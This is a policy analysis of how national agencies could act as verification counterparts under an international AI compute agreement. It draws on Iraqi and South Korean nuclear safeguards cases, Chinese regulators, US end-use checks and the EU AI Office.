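For most of the 1980s, the organisation that ran the inspected site at Tuwaitha also housed Iraq's secret programme. It is less clear how much the officials who kept the uranium accounts knew. They may seldom have had to lie, because safeguards at the time covered only declared material, not the other buildings at the site. The deception did involve the accounts in at least one case, when Iraqi staff put nuclear fuel into a model fuel bundle meant only for display and secretly produced about 3 grams of plutonium from it.

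The inspectors' working conditions helped the Iraqis. According to *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, visits required prior notice, and only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried them out since 1976. In a recollection published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, another inspector remembered earth banks that were supposed to protect against air attack. Inspectors did not know what was going on behind them.

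In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered their scientists to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and build a bomb within six months, but the Gulf War stopped them. A national counterpart that took orders from the same leaders could hardly have warned the IAEA.

Iraq was competent enough to account for its nuclear programme but concealed part of it. At Tarmiya, one of the hidden enrichment plants, it used a computerised inventory with bar codes to order spare parts. Yet its declaration of April 1991 listed only the nuclear material that the IAEA already knew about and omitted Tarmiya, according to the IAEA reports collected in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. Inspectors uncovered the rest with help from a defector, intelligence photographs and a large cache of Iraqi documents.

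Iraq later had a specialised office for dealing with inspections, the National Monitoring Directorate. The office counted 34 IAEA teams and 573 site inspections since May 1991 in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997). The same year, the IAEA told the Security Council in a report circulated by the United Nations (1997) that Iraq had long disclosed only what it thought the inspectors already knew.

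A compute agreement could make it harder for the counterpart to tailor its register to the inspectors' evidence by requiring it to file the register before seeing their sales records and satellite photographs. The rule would not expose a data centre that the inspectors knew nothing about.

### South Korea in 2004

The South Korean case involved far less material, and the government said it had not known what its scientists had done. In early 2000, researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a state laboratory, used lasers to produce 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10 percent and a maximum of 77 percent. The government said that only KAERI's president had authorised the experiments, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

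South Korea already had national inspectors, who had started work in 1997. They belonged to a division of KAERI, so the laboratory employed the people who inspected it. *Introduction to Korean SSAC and Application of RMS for IAEA Safeguards* (Min, 2006), a presentation from the agency that replaced them, calls this an "independency issue".

The government refused IAEA requests to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. It let inspectors in after the Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004, but at first did not allow them to take samples. It kept assuring them that the laser enrichment research involved no nuclear material. If ministers really did not know about the experiments, they were passing on the laboratory's false statement and using the state's authority to protect it.

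The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) confessed to its ministry in late June 2004. *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004) attributes the confession to fear of environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces to look for traces of nuclear material. The government told the IAEA in August, but its declaration was incomplete, and the IAEA's own checks found further work on converting uranium to metal.

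Sampling had also exposed an older secret experiment. In 1997 inspectors found two particles containing plutonium at a former KAERI site in Seoul. South Korea admitted nothing when the IAEA raised the matter in 1999, and explained the particles only in March 2004, after more samples had confirmed the finding. Scientists had dissolved a small fuel assembly in April and May 1982 to study plutonium separation. An official inventory dated 31 May 1982 listed the assembly as still in the reactor, and a 1983 report wrote it off as fuel that had never been in a reactor.

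The IAEA's Board of Governors called the failures to report a matter of serious concern. It also noted that the quantities were small, that nothing indicated the experiments had continued and that South Korea was cooperating. The Board added that the case demonstrated the usefulness of the Additional Protocol (IAEA, 2004).

South Korea then took inspection away from the laboratory, in several steps:

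- In October 2004 the government set up a separate nuclear control agency, which Kwak, Yoo and colleagues, in *The Effects of the Revised CPPNM on Legislative Framework*, place within the country's nuclear safety institute.
- In 2006 the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control took over. Slides from KINAC, as the institute is known, show it inspecting KAERI and the power companies and reporting to the science ministry. Training in safeguards became compulsory.
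- In 2011 a new commission took responsibility for safety and safeguards, and the ministry kept the promotion of nuclear energy, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Until then, one ministry had both promoted and regulated the industry.

In June 2008 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in South Korea remained in peaceful use. The conclusion followed both the first reforms and four years of IAEA visits, so it does not prove that the new institute was the deciding factor.

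The reforms did not free the regulator from politics. According to Lee, the commission effectively acknowledged criticism in 2022 that the previous government's policy against nuclear power had influenced it. That dispute was about energy policy, and the regulator's closeness to ministers does not seem to have damaged safeguards.

Reporting an embarrassing truth also hurt South Korea. Cheon, in *Toward Greater Transparency in Non-Nuclear Policy*, complains that the country's confidential report leaked within days and that foreign newspapers speculated about a weapons programme. A government that expects such treatment may discourage its counterpart from investigating thoroughly.

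### What a clean report is worth

A counterpart can do a great deal about people who deceive their own government, but almost nothing about a government that is itself cheating. In Iraq the government was cheating, while in South Korea, by the government's account, scientists were deceiving their own ministry.

In a hypothetical compute agreement with 100 member countries, 10 have a company that is hiding a cluster of chips from its government, 5 have a government that is hiding one itself, and 85 are complying. Competent counterparts that are independent of the companies might find and report 8 of the 10 company violations, but under government orders they would report none of the 5 government violations. The other 92 reports would be clean, although 2 would miss a company's violation and 5 would omit a government's. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a company violation from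 10 percent to about 2 percent, but slightly raises the chance of a government violation, from 5 percent to 5.4 percent.

Suppose that companies violate an agreement in 10 of 100 countries, and that regulators captured by those companies find only 2 of the violations. The other 98 countries would file clean reports, and the risk of a company violation in each would still be about 8 percent. These numbers are invented, but a clean report is weak evidence of compliance whenever the regulator misses most violations. Inspectors therefore need a counterpart that is competent and independent of industry, but to detect deception by the government, they also need their own evidence and rights of access. Giving the regulator real independence from ministers would make that deception harder, but outsiders could not count on the independence lasting.

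### The Chinese critique of independent regulators

ControlAI's plan calls for national regulators with strong licensing powers and "adequate independence from political decision-making". A critique published in 2025 argues that such independence is unrealistic in China, where central government, local government and favoured companies can all put pressure on a regulator. It recommends that treaty designers ask for competence and verifiability instead, citing China's civil nuclear sector as the model.

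The argument about political independence fits the Iraqi and South Korean evidence well. The critique is also right that Beijing may not know what its provinces are doing, a problem that treaty drafts tend to ignore. During the 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Data centres bring a province investment and prestige, so a counterpart in Beijing would need staff who could visit sites without relying on local officials.

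The critique's nuclear precedent is weaker. Like the United States, China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and accepts safeguards voluntarily. It offers the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, from which the IAEA has selected only a handful, including an enrichment plant with Russian centrifuges and a small research reactor near Beijing. The IAEA does not routinely inspect most of China's nearly 60 power reactors. China's Additional Protocol mainly covers its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons.

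China's nuclear bodies also do different jobs. The National Nuclear Safety Administration, part of the environment ministry, regulates reactor safety. The China Atomic Energy Authority deals with the IAEA and shares its leadership with the agency that oversees China's defence industry. A good safety record at the first body is weak evidence of how the second would behave if inspectors found something awkward.

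China's voluntary reporting on plutonium is a discouraging precedent. China used to declare its civilian stock to the IAEA every year, but after declaring about 41 kilograms for the end of 2016, it stopped for years. No treaty required the reports, so China broke no rule by stopping.

Chemical inspections are a better precedent. China is a full member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, has one of the largest chemical industries it covers, and has hosted several hundred inspections. The responsible office is in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), an ordinary economic ministry under the government's full control. This shows that such a ministry can handle declarations and visits on a large scale. But like BIS's chemical work, it doesn't show how a regulator would handle the conflict of interest over chips.

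### Chinese agencies that could be the counterpart

Several Chinese bodies already do part of what a compute counterpart would have to do.

| Agency | Relevant work | Main drawback as a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT | Licenses commercial data centres, helps plan computing infrastructure and runs chemical declarations | Promotes China's chip industry |
| National Development and Reform Commission, with the National Data Administration | Steers large investments and the location of data centres | Plans for growth and has little experience of inspection |
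| Cyberspace Administration of China | Registers public generative AI services and enforces data rules | Knows services better than hardware, and is closely tied to Party security policy |
| Ministry of Commerce | Licenses exports and receives American export-control officials | Sees trade better than domestic stocks, and is a party to the chip dispute |

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) looks like the most plausible counterpart. It knows the data-centre operators, has treaty experience, and oversees the agencies for atomic energy and the defence industry. Its links to those agencies might help to get inspectors near sensitive sites, or might give the defence industry an early say in what inspectors see.

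China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has an interest in the success of Chinese chipmakers, so if it also regulated them, one ministry would be promoting and policing the same industry. South Korea did not address this problem in its nuclear industry until 2011. Asking China to separate the two roles within MIIT would be more realistic than asking for a regulator independent of the Communist Party. Negotiators could ask for a chip-counting office whose staff are not judged on how many chips China makes.

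Chinese companies may also have reasons to hide chips from Beijing. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. A company that had bought forbidden or smuggled chips would not want them in a government register. A competent counterpart should be able to find them if its government wants them found.

### American end-use checks in China

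The United States already relies on a Chinese ministry to give American officials access to exported goods. In an end-use check, an American export-control officer visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where the exporter said and whether the buyer is using them as promised. In China, these visits follow a 2004 understanding between the two countries' commerce ministries. The Chinese ministry arranges each visit and sends its own officials along, so American officers cannot visit a company on their own.

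The arrangement's weakness is delay. Checks largely stopped during the pandemic, and in February 2022 BIS put 33 Chinese organisations on its Unverified List. Exporters must take extra steps before supplying buyers on this list because BIS cannot vouch for them. That October, BIS said that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it, the company would go on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, BIS would move the company to the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence.

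The policy penalised Chinese companies for their own ministry's delay, which gave them a reason to lobby it. By the end of 2022 the ministry had allowed enough checks for BIS to take about two dozen Chinese organisations off the Unverified List. BIS had removed a few on the day it announced the policy, so cooperation had begun to improve before the new deadlines could have had any effect. The February listings may have helped. Russia's cooperation did not improve, and in December BIS moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List.

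A ministry can be useful to inspectors even while it takes orders from a rival government, at least when obstruction has predictable consequences. The two American deadlines add up to 120 days, which would be far too long for a compute agreement because a company with 200,000 H100s could finish a very large training run in that time. Prearranged visits also leave time to borrow servers.

The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American goods. It would be less effective once China made enough good chips of its own, and China has no equal leverage over American data centres. An AI agreement would need a penalty that did not depend on trade. For example, if the counterpart had not opened a site within two days, the agreement could count every chip there as unverified and require the state to switch off the same number elsewhere.

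### The EU's AI Office

A regional counterpart would also put some distance between the register and a national government. The European Commission already collects nuclear material accounts directly from companies under Euratom, and its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Member states issue most export licences, so the Office does not decide which chips China may buy.

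The Office's powers apply to models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents, including information on the computing power used in training. It can also evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

Those rules do not require data centre owners to declare their chips, and the Office has no inspectorate to count them. The Act excludes military and national-security uses. It lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, but an international verification body is not a foreign regulator, so the EU would need a new provision to report to such a body.

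Another part of the Commission receives some of the missing data. Under EU energy rules, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use every year. About 700 H100s would reach that threshold, so the reports are a useful starting point for a list of sites. However, they do not include the number of AI chips at each site, and the rules exempt data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

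The Commission might also lack independence from industry, because it wants to help fund AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. It would then be vouching for the accounts of sites it had helped pay for. Euratom-style inspectors in a separate directorate would be better than adding a chip register to the AI Office's duties.

### A civilian regulator facing a security ministry

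The United States might create a civilian compute authority while China gives the job to a security ministry or its defence-industry agency. How much this difference matters depends first on whether there is an international body between them. If the two states verified each other directly, American engineers would hand chip records to officials whose colleagues collect intelligence. The two counterparts would hardly need to deal with each other if both reported to an international body. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have long worked with a mixture of regulators, foreign ministries and trade offices.

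A security ministry might be better at parts of the job. It could order a reluctant company to admit inspectors and get information from the armed forces that a civilian regulator would not receive. The American authority might file an honest declaration that left out military chips because nobody had told it about them. The Chinese ministry would know about such chips, though its government would decide whether to declare them.

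Pairing a civilian agency with a security ministry does more harm where the agreement leaves something to a counterpart's judgement, such as whether a building is too sensitive to enter or whether a question can wait. Officials trained to protect secrets will tend to refuse inspectors' requests. They may also treat the inspectors as spies and watch them closely, which would discourage employees from speaking to the inspectors. Members of Congress would ask why a civilian agency was opening American data centres while a security ministry guarded the Chinese ones.

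Wasil points out that international agreements do not replace national buy-in, and a demand for matching agencies could use up goodwill before talks turned to the chips. China could also easily satisfy the demand on paper by relabeling the same officials as a civilian agency. Negotiators would do better to require the same data and deadlines from both sides and to limit the share of chips that either may keep from inspectors. If one counterpart withheld 2 percent of its declared chips on security grounds and the other withheld 10 percent, the international body could report the difference without judging which agency was more independent.
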